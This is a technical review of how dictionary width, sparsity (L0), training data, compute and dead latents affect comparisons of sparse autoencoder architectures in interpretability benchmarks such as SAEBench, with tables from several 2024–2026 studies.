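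Matryoshka's absorption is 0.05 at 65k, only slightly worse than at 4k, so at 4k it was probably between 0 and 0.05. BatchTopK could have had even less absorption at 4k, which would reverse the ranking, but its score would then have had to rise about tenfold or more to reach 0.49 at 65k. A smaller Matryoshka lead at 4k is much easier to explain, since it requires only that BatchTopK had less absorption at 4k than at 65k.

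If Matryoshka's lead only shrinks at small widths, someone with a 4k dictionary loses little by using it, apart from slightly worse reconstruction and longer training. If the order reverses, Matryoshka is the worse choice for them. The published descriptions better support a shrinking lead, though they don't rule out a reversal for SCR.

### The missing advantage in Pythia-160M

Matryoshka's lead on SCR also depends on the language model. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage in Pythia-160M, even though the SAEs had the same architectures, widths and training data. Reconstruction trends were similar in both models, but trends in the scores that rely on labelled concepts (SCR, TPP, k-sparse probing and absorption) were quite different.

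They attribute this to the smaller model's abilities. SCR assumes that the language model represents gender, professions and product categories well, and Pythia-160M may not. If the language model doesn't separate two concepts clearly, a better SAE can't do much to separate them.

Another possible explanation is that a 65k dictionary is relatively larger for a smaller model. Gemma-2-2B's activation vectors have 2,304 numbers, so a 65k dictionary has an expansion factor of about 28. For Pythia-160M, the factor is about 85 at 65k and 21 at 16k. If Matryoshka's advantage depended only on the expansion factor and kept growing with it, Pythia's 65k SAEs should show it most clearly. They don't, which counts against this explanation. The two experiments also used different layers, so they don't isolate either explanation.

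The evidence that Matryoshka's SCR lead grows with width comes from a single layer of one language model. Karvonen and colleagues sensibly focus on Gemma-2-2B because it is closer to the models people use, but the Pythia results suggest that a larger dictionary may not always reveal the same advantage.

### Atomic interpretable units at three widths

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, published in October 2026, reanalyses all 252 SAEBench SAEs and several hundred others. It proposes that latents should serve as atomic interpretable units, basic parts of an explanation that each stand for one concept. By that standard, a good dictionary would cover all the relevant concepts without duplicates, give each latent a single meaning, have no dead latents, and use only a few latents at a time.

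By this standard, a dictionary that is too narrow must omit or combine concepts, and one that is too wide must duplicate concepts or leave latents unused. Since the right width for a real language model is unknown, the study uses measurable substitutes such as reconstruction error and the similarity of decoder directions.

The study adds 162 SAEs trained on three small language models (GPT-2 small, OPT-125M and a one-layer model trained on children's stories). The SAEs cover six architectures, all except P-anneal, with three sparsity settings at each of the same three widths as SAEBench. Each SAE was trained on about 74 million tokens, far fewer than the 500 million in SAEBench.

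To measure interpretability, the study introduces a harder test of whether a description fits a latent. A language model reads the description and ranks three passages by how strongly they activate the latent. Guessing would give the right order one time in six. The test covers 80 latents from each SAE, including equal numbers of more and less dominant ones. A latent's dominance is its average share of the total activation on a token.

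At each of the three widths, the highest-scoring SAE is a P-anneal SAE trained on Pythia-160M, with 78.8% at 4k, 78.8% at 16k and 76.5% at 65k. No other architecture exceeds 73.5% at any of these widths. However, these are the best results among many SAEs, so luck may have raised them, and all three SAEs have a low L0, between 23 and 38. The study's main comparison of architectures combines all the widths, so it doesn't show whether the order below first place also stays the same across widths.

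The study also correlates two SAEBench scores, TPP and RAVEL, with other qualities of an SAE. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means that two measures rank the SAEs in the same order and −1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. The "distinct and interpretable" measure is high only if an SAE has few duplicate latents and its latents are easy to describe.

| Width | TPP and Loss Recovered | TPP and distinct, interpretable latents | RAVEL and Loss Recovered | RAVEL and distinct, interpretable latents |
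|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4k | 0.83 | −0.18 | 0.98 | −0.45 |
| 16k | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.98 | −0.33 |
| 65k | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.96 | −0.19 |

TPP and RAVEL are meant to measure how well an SAE separates concepts, but at every width they follow reconstruction accuracy much more closely. The study's explanation is that an SAE has to capture a concept before anyone can edit it. L0 probably also accounts for much of the correlation, because the calculation combines SAEs with very different L0, and Karvonen and colleagues found that Loss Recovered, TPP and RAVEL all improve as L0 rises. The correlations therefore don't show that the architecture with the best reconstruction scores highest on TPP and RAVEL when L0 is equal. Matryoshka is a counterexample at 65k, since it leads on both scores despite slightly worse reconstruction.

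The change with width is more relevant to rankings. TPP follows reconstruction less closely at 65k than at 4k, and its correlation with distinct, interpretable latents becomes positive, although only the 65k value is statistically significant. An architecture that sacrifices some reconstruction to keep concepts separate should therefore gain more on TPP in a wide dictionary. This fits Matryoshka's growing lead, but the evidence is indirect because the study doesn't calculate the correlations for each architecture.

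Loss Recovered and Automated Interpretability show a similar trade-off. Their correlation is −0.88 at 4k and −0.66 over all widths. In a small dictionary, the SAEs that reconstruct best usually have the latents that are hardest to describe, so a comparison at 4k that reports only one of these scores is especially likely to be one-sided.

Width has only a weak and inconsistent effect on dominance, the share of the activation that comes from a few dominant latents. This share tends to fall modestly as the dictionary grows in ReLU-type SAEs, but it hardly changes or rises slightly in TopK and BatchTopK SAEs.

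The study also concludes that sparser SAEs rely more on their dominant latents, consistently across widths. In the SAEBench SAEs, this holds for ReLU and P-anneal, whose correlations are between 0.84 and 0.99 at every width, but not for JumpReLU on Pythia-160M, where the correlation is 0.85 at 4k, −0.37 at 16k and 0.13 at 65k. Each value comes from only six SAEs, so the change of sign may be noise, but the JumpReLU results don't support a general claim that width is unimportant to this pattern.

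**Duplicate latents.** Redundancy shows the clearest reversal in the published numbers. In the study, two latents count as redundant if their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The table gives the number of redundant pairs among the most dominant quarter of latents in the new SAEs for GPT-2 small. The counts appear to combine the three sparsity settings. They can be compared within a row but not between rows, because the number of latents examined differs between rows.

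| Width | ReLU | JumpReLU | Fewer duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4k | 9,231 | 18,665 | ReLU |
| 16k | 54,739 | 5,573 | JumpReLU |
| 65k | 188,940 | 5,714 | JumpReLU |

ReLU has about half as many redundant pairs as JumpReLU at a width of 4k but about 33 times as many at 65k. A researcher who wanted fewer redundant pairs would therefore choose ReLU after testing only 4k dictionaries and JumpReLU after testing only 65k dictionaries.

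The reversal doesn't occur in every language model. In the model trained on children's stories, ReLU has far more redundant pairs among its dominant latents at all three widths. If all latents count, JumpReLU has more redundant pairs in that model at 4k and 16k, and ReLU has more at 65k. This reversal is less convincing because, on average, about half of the redundant pairs in JumpReLU SAEs include a latent that never fired in the sample. Such latents can look alike because training barely changed them.

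Even the GPT-2 result doesn't prove that width alone causes the reversal. The study used the same penalty settings at every width and didn't match L0 between ReLU and JumpReLU, so the two architectures may also differ in sparsity, by different amounts at each width. According to the study, tuning the SAEs to comparable L0 could reverse some of its findings about architectures. Retraining both architectures at 4k and 65k with the same L0 would show whether the reversal still occurs.

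## Sparsity, training data, compute and dead latents: what else changes with width

The SAEs behind the reversal in duplicate latents had equal widths but different L0. SAEs of equal width can also differ in how fully they are trained, how much compute their training used and how many of their latents are dead. These quantities often change with width, so in a width series their effects can look like effects of the number of latents.

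### The best L0 depends on the width

Researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice, training SAEs at several L0 values and plotting reconstruction against sparsity. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue that a dictionary has a correct L0 and that training at any other value gives latents that mix several features. They tested this on artificial data with 50 known, randomly correlated features that became steadily rarer from the first to the last. Inputs contained 11 features on average.

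In one experiment, BatchTopK SAEs had 50 latents, one for each feature. With an L0 of 11, the SAE learned all the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed in parts of correlated features. With an L0 of 18, some latents were mixed but many were still correct.

Squared error causes this, just as it causes hedging in narrow dictionaries. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built by hand from the true features had an error of 4.88. A plot of reconstruction against L0 would therefore rank the trained SAE higher, even though its dictionary is wrong.

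Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained SAEs with only 25 latents on the same data. The best use of 25 latents is to represent the 25 most common features, and each input contains 7.6 of those on average. The latents were cleanest when L0 was near 7.6, although some hedging remained because half the features had no latent.

So no single L0 suits both widths. At an L0 of 11, the narrow SAE is 45% above its best value, and at an L0 of 7.6, the wide one is 31% below its best value. Matching the active share of the dictionary doesn't work either. An L0 of 11 is 22% of the wide SAE's 50 latents, but 22% of the narrow SAE's 25 latents is 5.5, which is too low.

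Doubling the width multiplied the best L0 by about 1.45 in this experiment, but the factor depends on how common the added features are. Going from 16k to 65k adds 49,152 latents. If each represented a feature that occurs on one token in 10,000, the best L0 would rise by only about 5.

For language models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for the best L0 without varying the width. They used the average similarity between pairs of decoder directions as an indicator, because it rises when many latents mix in the same features. In dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, this indicator suggested an L0 of about 200, where probing also worked best. It is more useful for ruling out values that are far too low than for finding an exact optimum.

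Most SAEBench comparisons use an L0 between 20 and 200, so many of the SAEs compared may be too sparse. If the best L0 rises with width, an L0 of 40 is further from it in a 65k dictionary than in a 4k one. Probing and SCR scores could then decline with width partly because the sparsity is unsuitable. The choice of L0 can also change the gap between architectures. At high L0, JumpReLU SAEs did much better at probing than BatchTopK SAEs, perhaps because each JumpReLU latent has its own threshold.

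Studies that vary width often keep L0 constant. *ECG-InterpBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that read heart recordings, uses an L0 of 96 at every width from 768 to 24,576, so the share of latents that are active falls from 12.5% to 0.4%. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* includes a control with $k$ fixed at 128 for dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 32,768 latents. Its other controls use $k = 32$ at the two smaller widths and $k = 64$ at the largest. Because nobody yet knows the best L0 for each width, comparing widths under more than one sparsity rule is a sensible precaution.

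### How far unmatched L0 can distort a width series

Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, counted how many latents in the Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B noticeably affect the model's output. They estimated each latent's effect from its activation and the gradient of the output. They set the threshold so that 2% of the latents in the 16k dictionary (328) passed, and kept the same threshold for wider dictionaries.

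Sarkar and Deka ran this test on the release's default ("canonical") SAEs and on SAEs chosen to have similar L0 at every width. In the series with matched L0, the number of influential latents rose from 328 at 16k to 1,427 at 1M. In the canonical series, it reached 28,801. The same 64-fold increase in width therefore appeared to multiply the number by 4.35 or by 88, depending on which SAEs were used. They attribute the difference to L0, which rises with width in the canonical series. When more latents fire on each token, more of them pass the threshold.

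They also describe a dip at 65,536 latents and say that the canonical series inflates it because the canonical SAE at that width has a higher L0. Their printed counts show the dip only in the matched series, which falls from 328 at 16k to 171 at 65k and then recovers. The canonical counts rise throughout, so if the printed counts are right, the higher L0 raised the count at 65k and hid the dip.

Sarkar and Deka treat the matched series as the genuine measurement, and it does better show the effect of width at a fixed L0. But if the best L0 rises with width, the 1M dictionary's L0 may be too low in the matched series, and a well-tuned dictionary of that size could have a count higher than 1,427.

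### Wider dictionaries need more training data

SAEBench trains every dictionary on 500 million tokens, so at the same L0, the average latent in a wider dictionary has fewer examples to learn from. At an L0 of 40, the average latent fires about 4.9 million times during training in a 4k dictionary, but only about 305,000 times, or one sixteenth as often, in a 65k dictionary.

Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, measured how much data different widths need. In 96 runs, they trained BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 32 on layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B, using four widths and three training lengths. At each length, they varied how many different activation vectors the SAE saw, from a small set repeated 128 times to a set with no repeats.

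Their main score is explained variance, the share of the activations' variation that the SAE reproduces. They call a run saturated once it comes within 0.005 of the best score for the same width and training length. The table gives the best explained variance for each combination and the range in which saturation began in the longest runs.

| Width | 128 million tokens | 640 million tokens | 1.28 billion tokens | Unique activations needed in the longest runs |
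|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16k | 0.639 | 0.652 | 0.653 | 20–40 million |
| 32k | 0.661 | 0.680 | 0.681 | 40–80 million |
| 64k | 0.665 | 0.700 | 0.703 | 80–160 million |
| 128k | 0.673 | 0.711 | 0.720 | 160–320 million |

Each doubling of width roughly doubles the number of unique activations needed, so the minimum is about 1,200 per latent at every width. Each doubling also raises explained variance by 0.02 to 0.03 in the longest runs.

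The measured benefit of width depends on how long the dictionaries are trained. The 128k dictionary is ahead of the 16k one by 0.034 after 128 million tokens and by 0.067 after 1.28 billion. The 16k dictionary has almost stopped improving by 640 million tokens, while the 128k one is still improving. A short training run can therefore understate the advantage of a wide dictionary by about half.

Limited training data probably does not affect SAEBench's reconstruction results much. Its SAEs were trained on 500 million tokens, well above the 80 to 160 million unique activations that a 64k dictionary needed, and doubling the training length from 640 million tokens added only 0.0035 to explained variance at that width. These figures are only a rough guide because they come from single training runs on another language model. The extra SAEs in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* are a greater concern because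 they were trained on only about 74 million tokens each. In Koriagin and colleagues' experiment, stopping at 128 million tokens lowered explained variance by 0.038 for the 64k dictionary but only 0.014 for the 16k one.

Absorption increases with training time. Koriagin and colleagues found that absorption in their 32k and 64k dictionaries also rose with the number of unique activations. A wide SAE that stops training early may therefore look worse on reconstruction, but better on absorption, than it would after full training.

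Training SAEs on the same amount of data can also favour one architecture. In their December 2024 post, Karvonen and colleagues report that TopK SAEs needed fewer tokens than ReLU SAEs to become easy to interpret. If both architectures finished learning within the token budget at a width of 4k but only TopK did at 65k, TopK's lead would grow with width, and longer training would remove that growth. Researchers could detect this by saving each SAE at several points in training and checking whether the gap between the architectures has stopped changing.

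L0 can dominate a result even when width and training data are equal. Koriagin and colleagues trained three architectures with 32k latents on 640 million tokens. JumpReLU reached an explained variance of 0.763 with an L0 of about 100, while TopK and BatchTopK reached about 0.68 with an L0 of 32. This gap of 0.08 is larger than the gain from making a BatchTopK dictionary eight times as wide. Koriagin and colleagues rightly decline to rank the architectures by this gap.

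### Matching by width, training compute or parameters

An ordinary SAE with $M$ latents, trained on $n$-dimensional activations, has about $2nM$ parameters, nearly all of them in the encoder and decoder matrices. Two ordinary SAEs of equal width on the same layer therefore have almost the same number of parameters and take similar compute to train. This isn't true of some newer designs, so which design scores better can depend on whether the comparison matches width, parameter count or compute.

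A Gated SAE has only a few more parameters than a ReLU SAE of the same width, but it takes up to 50% more compute to train because its loss requires running the decoder twice. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues therefore gave the ReLU baseline 50% more latents in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). The Gated SAE still had better Loss Recovered at a given L0 in every language model they tested.

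Matching compute by giving the baseline a wider dictionary can favour either SAE, depending on the metric. Wider dictionaries usually reconstruct better, so the match favoured the baseline on reconstruction, and the Gated SAE would probably have won by more at equal width. On absorption, the match would probably have favoured the Gated SAE, because extra latents tend to increase absorption.

The comparison also depends on which parts of training are counted. Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that total training time usually rises by much less than 50%, because much of that time is spent running the language model or reading stored activations.

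The same reasoning applies to the Matryoshka SAE, which Bussmann and colleagues found takes about 50% longer to train than BatchTopK. A researcher could equalise training time by giving BatchTopK about 98,000 latents instead of 65,536, or 750 million tokens instead of 500 million. Either change would probably increase BatchTopK's absorption and might widen its small lead on reconstruction. Matryoshka's extra training time is therefore unlikely to explain its lead on absorption.

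*Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) gives a clear example of the winner changing. A Switch SAE consists of several smaller SAEs, called experts, and a router that sends each activation vector to one of them. Adding experts adds latents but hardly any compute, since only one expert runs for each vector.

Mudide and colleagues compared the Switch SAE with an ordinary TopK SAE of 24,576 latents on GPT-2 small. At equal compute, the Switch SAE reconstructed activations better, but each of its experts had 24,576 latents, so a Switch SAE with eight experts had 196,608 in total. TopK was better when the two had equal width, with the 24,576 latents divided among the experts. The Switch SAE still beat ReLU at that width, with a small fraction of the compute.

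Part of the reason is that different experts often need the same feature, so each must learn its own copy. In the Switch SAEs of equal width, 5% to 10% of the decoder directions had a near-duplicate, compared with none in TopK. Each token can also use far fewer latents than the stated width. With 128 experts, a token can use only the 192 latents in the expert that receives it. Mudide and colleagues found that the gap at equal width narrows as the dictionaries grow, so it may matter less for very large ones.

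Someone with a limited training budget should probably prefer the comparison with equal compute, but anyone who has to inspect the latents by hand should prefer the one with equal width, because reading eight times as many latents is much more work.

In an ordinary SAE, each decoder direction has a value for every number in the activation vector. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) allows only a few nonzero values per direction, at random positions fixed before training. On Qwen2.5-3B, a 16k dictionary with seven such values per latent has 293 times fewer learned decoder values than an ordinary one. An ordinary SAE of the same width reconstructs better but takes far more storage.

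Mendoza-Smith had to shrink the ordinary dictionary to compare the two designs at an equal number of parameters. With 30 values per latent, the 16k Expander SAE has as many parameters as an ordinary SAE with 240 latents. The table shows Loss Recovered for both designs at layer 12 of two language models, with an L0 of 64. The slower search chooses the active latents one at a time instead of using the trained encoder.

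| Language model | How the SAE chooses active latents | Expander SAE, 16,384 latents | Ordinary SAE, 240 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Trained encoder | 0.894 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Slower search | 0.914 | 0.909 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Trained encoder | 0.707 | 0.767 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Slower search | 0.765 | 0.772 |

The ordinary SAE does better with the trained encoders, but with the slower search its lead nearly disappears on Llama, and the Expander SAE does better on Qwen. On the much smaller Pythia-70M, the Expander SAE did better by 0.10 to 0.21 at every parameter budget where the two could be compared. So which SAE does better at equal parameters depends on the language model and on the method used to select latents.

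Mendoza-Smith argues that cutting latents to match parameters changes the problem the SAE has to solve. The change in relative sparsity supports this, since an L0 of 64 is 0.4% of 16,384 latents but 27% of 240. The activation vectors in these two models have 2,048 dimensions, so 240 latents are also far too few to separate features in superposition. The ordinary SAE can still win on Loss Recovered, so winning on that score is weak evidence that an SAE is useful for interpretation.

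Parameter matching is still useful for someone who needs to store many dictionaries, but it is a poor test of which architecture finds better latents because it gives different designs very different widths.

SAEs with equal width and equal parameter counts can also differ greatly in compute. *Shaped SAEs* notes that its design uses as much compute as a TopK SAE of equal width, while an SAE that uses matching pursuit, which picks latents one after another, needs $k$ sequential encoder passes.

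### Dead latents and the correction for ReLU

Dead latents can reverse a conclusion even when stated widths match, as Karvonen and colleagues' first results for ReLU SAEs show. In a December 2024 post, they compared absorption across architectures at a width of 65k and found less in ReLU SAEs than in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs. They concluded that the field had made absorption significantly worse by adopting the newer designs for their better reconstruction. The post also mentions that the ReLU SAEs had many dead latents and that the team planned to improve the training of these SAEs.

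For the March 2025 release, Karvonen and colleagues replaced the original ReLU training method with a later one from Anthropic. ReLU SAEs then had the highest absorption. After some inspection, they concluded that a high percentage of dead latents had probably caused the low absorption in the first results.

This explanation fits how absorption works, since a dead latent can't absorb anything. A 65k dictionary behaves like a narrower one when many of its specific latents are dead, so the failure in training looked like an advantage of the architecture.

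The evidence that dead latents are the cause is inconclusive. The new training method may have changed more than the number of live latents, and Karvonen and colleagues also loosened the settings of the absorption score between the releases. Scoring the old SAEs with the new settings would show how much the looser settings mattered. Training narrower ReLU SAEs with as many live latents as the old ones would test the dead-latent explanation more directly.

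SAEs with the same width, L0 and number of parameters can still have different numbers of live latents. On Pythia-70M, Mendoza-Smith tested a version of the Expander SAE in which many latents share the same positions for their values. In this version, 6.2% of latents were dead, compared with 0.7% in the normal version, although both had the same width, L0 and number of learned values.

The number of live latents depends on how much text is tested and on the cut-off for calling a latent dead. Mendoza-Smith counts a latent as dead if it never fires in 5,000 tokens. A latent that fires on one token in 50,000 would be counted as dead about 90% of the time, even though it works. Wide dictionaries have more of these latents, so a short test overcounts their dead latents.

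Sarkar and Deka instead count latents that fire on more than one token in 10,000. By this count, 15,973 latents (97%) are active in the 16k dictionary and 249,566 (24%) in the 1M dictionary. The other 76% are not necessarily dead, because at an L0 of 100 the average latent in a 1M dictionary would fire on slightly less than one token in 10,000 even if every latent worked. Published counts of live latents are therefore comparable only if they use the same cut-off and enough text to observe rare latents.

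### What each kind of matching controls

Comparing autoencoders of equal stated width is the best starting point for choosing an architecture at a given dictionary size, with L0 matched at several levels and the number of live latents reported beside the scores. The other kinds of matching suit narrower questions.

| What the comparison matches | What it holds fixed | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
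| Stated width | The number of latents, and nearly the number of parameters in ordinary SAEs | L0, live latents, training compute and how close each SAE is to fully trained |
| L0 | The average number of active latents per token | The active share of the dictionary, and the distance from the best L0 for each width |
| Active share | L0 divided by width | L0 itself, and the distance from the best L0 for each width |
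| Training tokens | The amount of data each SAE sees | The number of examples per latent, and how close each SAE is to fully trained |
| Training until scores level off | How close each SAE is to its best result on those scores | Training tokens, compute, and scores that are still changing |
| Training compute | The amount of calculation during training | Width, parameters and the time spent producing activations |
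| Parameter count | The storage each SAE needs | Width and active share, if the designs use different numbers of parameters per latent |
| Live latents | The number of latents in use, for a given cut-off and sample of text | Stated width, and the cost of latents that never fire |

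## How published architecture comparisons handle width

Researchers choose the width of every SAE they train, so stated width is one of the easiest things to match in a comparison. Matching it is harder when the baselines are SAEs that someone else trained and released.

The table below covers ten papers from 2025 and 2026 that train or compare several SAE architectures. They came from searches for architecture comparisons and for work on dictionary width, so papers that address width are probably overrepresented. The counts cover only these ten papers, and some recent designs, such as OrtSAE and KronSAE, are missing.

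Three of the ten papers have not come up before. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes ConSDL, a method that drops the encoder and finds each input's active latents by repeated optimisation. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) tests whether eight architectures help detect illegal moves inside OthelloGPT, a small model trained on moves from the board game Othello. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) measures how much training data four architectures need.

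| Paper | Widths | Same width for all architectures | L0 matched | Training data matched | Runs per setting | Order checked at a second width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and colleagues | 4k, 16k, 65k | Yes | Approximately | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| Bussmann and colleagues | 4k, 16k, 65k | Yes | Yes, for TopK and BatchTopK | Yes | 1 for the baselines | Yes |
| Tian and colleagues | SAEBench widths | Yes | Approximately | Yes | 1 | Yes, but too noisy to rank |
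| *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (its new SAEs) | 4k, 16k, 65k | Yes | No | Yes | 1 | In part |
| Koriagin and colleagues | 32k | Yes | No | Yes | 1 | No |
| *Shaped SAEs* | 16K, 32K | Yes | Approximately | For TopK only | No repeats described | For one baseline at one layer |
| Choi and colleagues | 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 | Yes | Approximately | Yes | 3 | Yes |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Differ between SAEs | No | Not in the main text | Not in the main text | 1 | No |
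| Cao and colleagues | 8,192 | Yes | Approximately | No, mixes released and new SAEs | 1 | Not in the main comparison |
| Ghosh and colleagues | 16k and 65k in the main examples | No, but they do not rank architectures | Within each example | Varied on purpose | No repeats described | No |

Eight of the ten papers compare architectures at equal stated width. Only Karvonen et al., Bussmann et al. and Choi et al. report results at several widths in enough detail to compare how the architectures rank at each, and only Choi et al. trained each SAE more than once.

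The papers also overlap more than the table suggests, because Bussmann et al., Tian et al., *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, *Shaped SAEs* and van der Ben et al. all use SAEs from SAEBench. Much of the evidence on whether rankings hold at a second width therefore comes from one set of training runs.

Cao and colleagues compared architectures at a single width and carefully controlled for sparsity. With default settings, L0 ranged from 32.5 to 1,808 across architectures, and they note that this difference could explain any gap between two SAEs. They found the L0 at which each architecture did best on a set of board-game scores, averaged the eight values to get 219, and picked the SAE of each type closest to that target. The chosen SAEs had L0s between 184 and 260. The Gated SAE detected illegal moves best, with an AUC of about 0.75, compared with 0.68 for the model's own activations.

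All eight SAEs have 8,192 latents, so that result applies to one width. Cao and colleagues chose them from a pool of 516 trained SAEs, only half of which have that width. Repeating the comparison on the other half would probably have needed little new training.

### When a strong baseline exists at only one width

*Shaped SAEs* proposes the matched filter SAE, or MF-SAE. It passes the activation vector through a learned linear transformation, compares the result with a dictionary of directions of length 1, and keeps the $k$ best matches. It then uses the same directions to rebuild the vector. The paper trains this design with 16K and 32K latents at layers 12 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B, and compares it with public SAEs of the same width. The choice of opponents depends on the width and the layer:

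| | 16K | 32K |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 12 | TopK and JumpReLU | JumpReLU and Matryoshka |
| Layer 20 | JumpReLU | Matryoshka |

The main text reports the 16K results, in which MF-SAE beats every available baseline on SAEBench's probing tasks at both layers and both L0 levels shown (40 and 80). Its lead is only marginal on SAE Probes, the set of 113 tasks from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. According to the introduction, MF-SAE outperforms state-of-the-art SAEs on SAEBench, but the 16K comparison includes no Matryoshka SAE.

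The Matryoshka results are in an appendix, at a width of 32K and an L0 of 40. On SAE Probes, the new design, MF-SAE, leads slightly in the main text, but in the appendix it ties with Matryoshka at layer 12 and trails it at layer 20.

The baselines change along with the width, so the apparent change in ranking may not be due to width. MF-SAE may do relatively worse at 32K, or Matryoshka may be a stronger baseline than TopK and JumpReLU at either width. At layer 20, no baseline appears at both widths, so the paper's results can't separate these explanations. At layer 12, JumpReLU is the only baseline that appears at both widths.

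A 16K Matryoshka baseline would help. The paper describes the 32K SAE as the only Matryoshka configuration available for Gemma-2-2B, but the SAEBench grid includes 16K Matryoshka SAEs for layer 12 with target L0 levels of 40 and 80, the same levels as in the main text. It seems the main comparison could therefore have included Matryoshka at layer 12 without training another SAE. Including it at layer 20 would have required training one.

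The paper handles training data better. Its own SAEs were trained on about 28.7 million tokens, far fewer than most public ones. SAEBench also released SAEs saved partway through training, so the paper could compare MF-SAE with both the final version of a TopK SAE and one saved after about 30 million tokens. It had no partly trained SAEs to use for Gemma Scope, whose 16k SAEs were trained on 4 billion tokens, about 140 times as many as MF-SAE. The paper lists this difference among its limitations.

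### When width and architecture change together

Van der Ben and colleagues asked whether automated interpretability scores are stable enough to compare SAEs. These scores depend on choices unrelated to the SAE: the collection of texts, the random draw of examples, the language model that writes the description, and the wording of the description. The researchers estimated how much of the variation in scores comes from each of these choices and how much from the architecture.

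Architecture explains little of the variation in test scores. In one test, simulation, a language model predicts how strongly a latent fires on each token. For SAEs on Pythia-160M, the random draw of examples explains 59% of the variation in simulation scores, while architecture explains less than 7%. For SAEs on Apertus-8B, architecture explains at most 11% of the variation in any test. In the test where it explains 11%, the choice of text collection explains 50%.

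The figure for architecture includes any effect of width, because the three SAEs that van der Ben and colleagues compare for each language model (BatchTopK, Matryoshka and a standard SAE) are "of varying sizes". With only one SAE per architecture, the two effects can't be separated.

The direction of the error depends on which SAE is wider. Karvonen and colleagues found that automated interpretability generally improves with width in every architecture. If the better architecture also has the wider dictionary, architecture appears to matter more than it does, and the main conclusion, that the choice of texts and examples matters more than the SAE, is safe. If the better architecture has the narrower dictionary, the effects of width and architecture partly cancel. This could hide a real difference between architectures, so the main conclusion is weaker.

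There is also a difference between comparing individual latents and comparing whole SAEs. Most of the instability is in the scores of individual latents, but an architecture comparison uses the average over many latents. Van der Ben and colleagues aimed for about 250 latents in each experiment. They measure gaps between SAEs with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. With 250 latents in each group, its standard error is about

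$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{250}} \approx 0.09$$

The largest gap on Pythia-160M is 0.44, between Matryoshka and the standard SAE on simulation. That is almost five standard errors, so an unlucky choice of latents probably doesn't explain it. The same two SAEs differ by only 0.10 and 0.01 on two of the other tests, which could easily be noise. Comparing averages can therefore reveal a moderate difference between two SAEs, but not whether it comes from the architecture, the width or something else in training.

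Average scores also depend on the texts. The mean simulation score on Pythia-160M ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 across four text collections. Copying a baseline's score from another paper, instead of rescoring the baseline on the same texts, could add an error of up to 0.14 even if the widths match.

### A comparison that shows the order at three widths

Choi and colleagues compare seven methods at three widths and three levels of L0 (about 32, 64 and 128). They use four models, two for images and two for text, and train every SAE with three random seeds. All four models have activation vectors with 768 dimensions, and the widths are 4, 8 and 16 times that number (3,072, 6,144 and 12,288).

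Their main score, which is not in SAEBench, measures how similar the dictionaries from two training runs are. For each pair of runs, they match the latents one to one and average the cosine similarity of the matched decoder directions. A score of 1 would mean both runs learned the same directions. A low score suggests many latents depend on the random seed, which makes them a poor guide to what the model represents.

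The methods' ranking changes with width. The table gives the scores for four of the methods on GPT-2 Small with an L0 of about 32. MP-SAE uses matching pursuit.

| | 3,072 latents | 6,144 latents | 12,288 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| ConSDL | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| MP-SAE | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| TopK | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Dead latents in the ReLU SAE | 6 | 845 | 7,243 |

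ReLU has the highest reproducibility score of the seven methods at the smallest width (3,072 latents) and the lowest at the largest (12,288). Scores vary between seeds by only about 0.01 for the four methods in the table, so chance can't explain ReLU's fall. A comparison at a single width could therefore rank ReLU first or last, depending on the width chosen.

Dead latents may explain the collapse. At the largest width, 59% of the ReLU latents are dead (last row of the table), and there is little reason for dead latents to point in the same directions in every run. The collapse also depends on L0. At 12,288 latents, raising L0 to about 128 leaves only 119 dead latents, and ReLU's score rises to 0.84, compared with 0.69 for TopK. At that L0, ReLU scores higher than TopK at all three widths. The reversal does affect users who want a wide, very sparse ReLU dictionary, but better training might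 remove it.

The full tables show that ReLU does much worse than TopK in one of the nine combinations of width and L0 on GPT-2 Small. Averaging over all nine hides this reversal and makes ReLU look like the safer choice, with a mean of 0.81 against 0.77 for TopK.

ConSDL, the method Choi and colleagues propose, also loses its lead in some settings. On CLIP, a model that processes images, with an L0 of about 32, ConSDL scores 0.85, 0.76 and 0.64 as width increases, while MP-SAE scores 0.79, 0.75 and 0.69 and so leads at the largest width. With an L0 of 64, MP-SAE also leads at the largest width, but only by 0.02. With an L0 of 128, ConSDL leads at every width.

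MP-SAE's similarity score may be inflated, because about a fifth of its latents at the largest width are near-duplicates, and Choi and colleagues find that duplicates can raise the score. They also measure whether matched latents fire on the same inputs. ConSDL leads on that measure at all three widths on CLIP with an L0 of 32, so whether the winner changes with width depends on the measure used. At the largest width, ConSDL scores 0.56 and MP-SAE scores 0.27.

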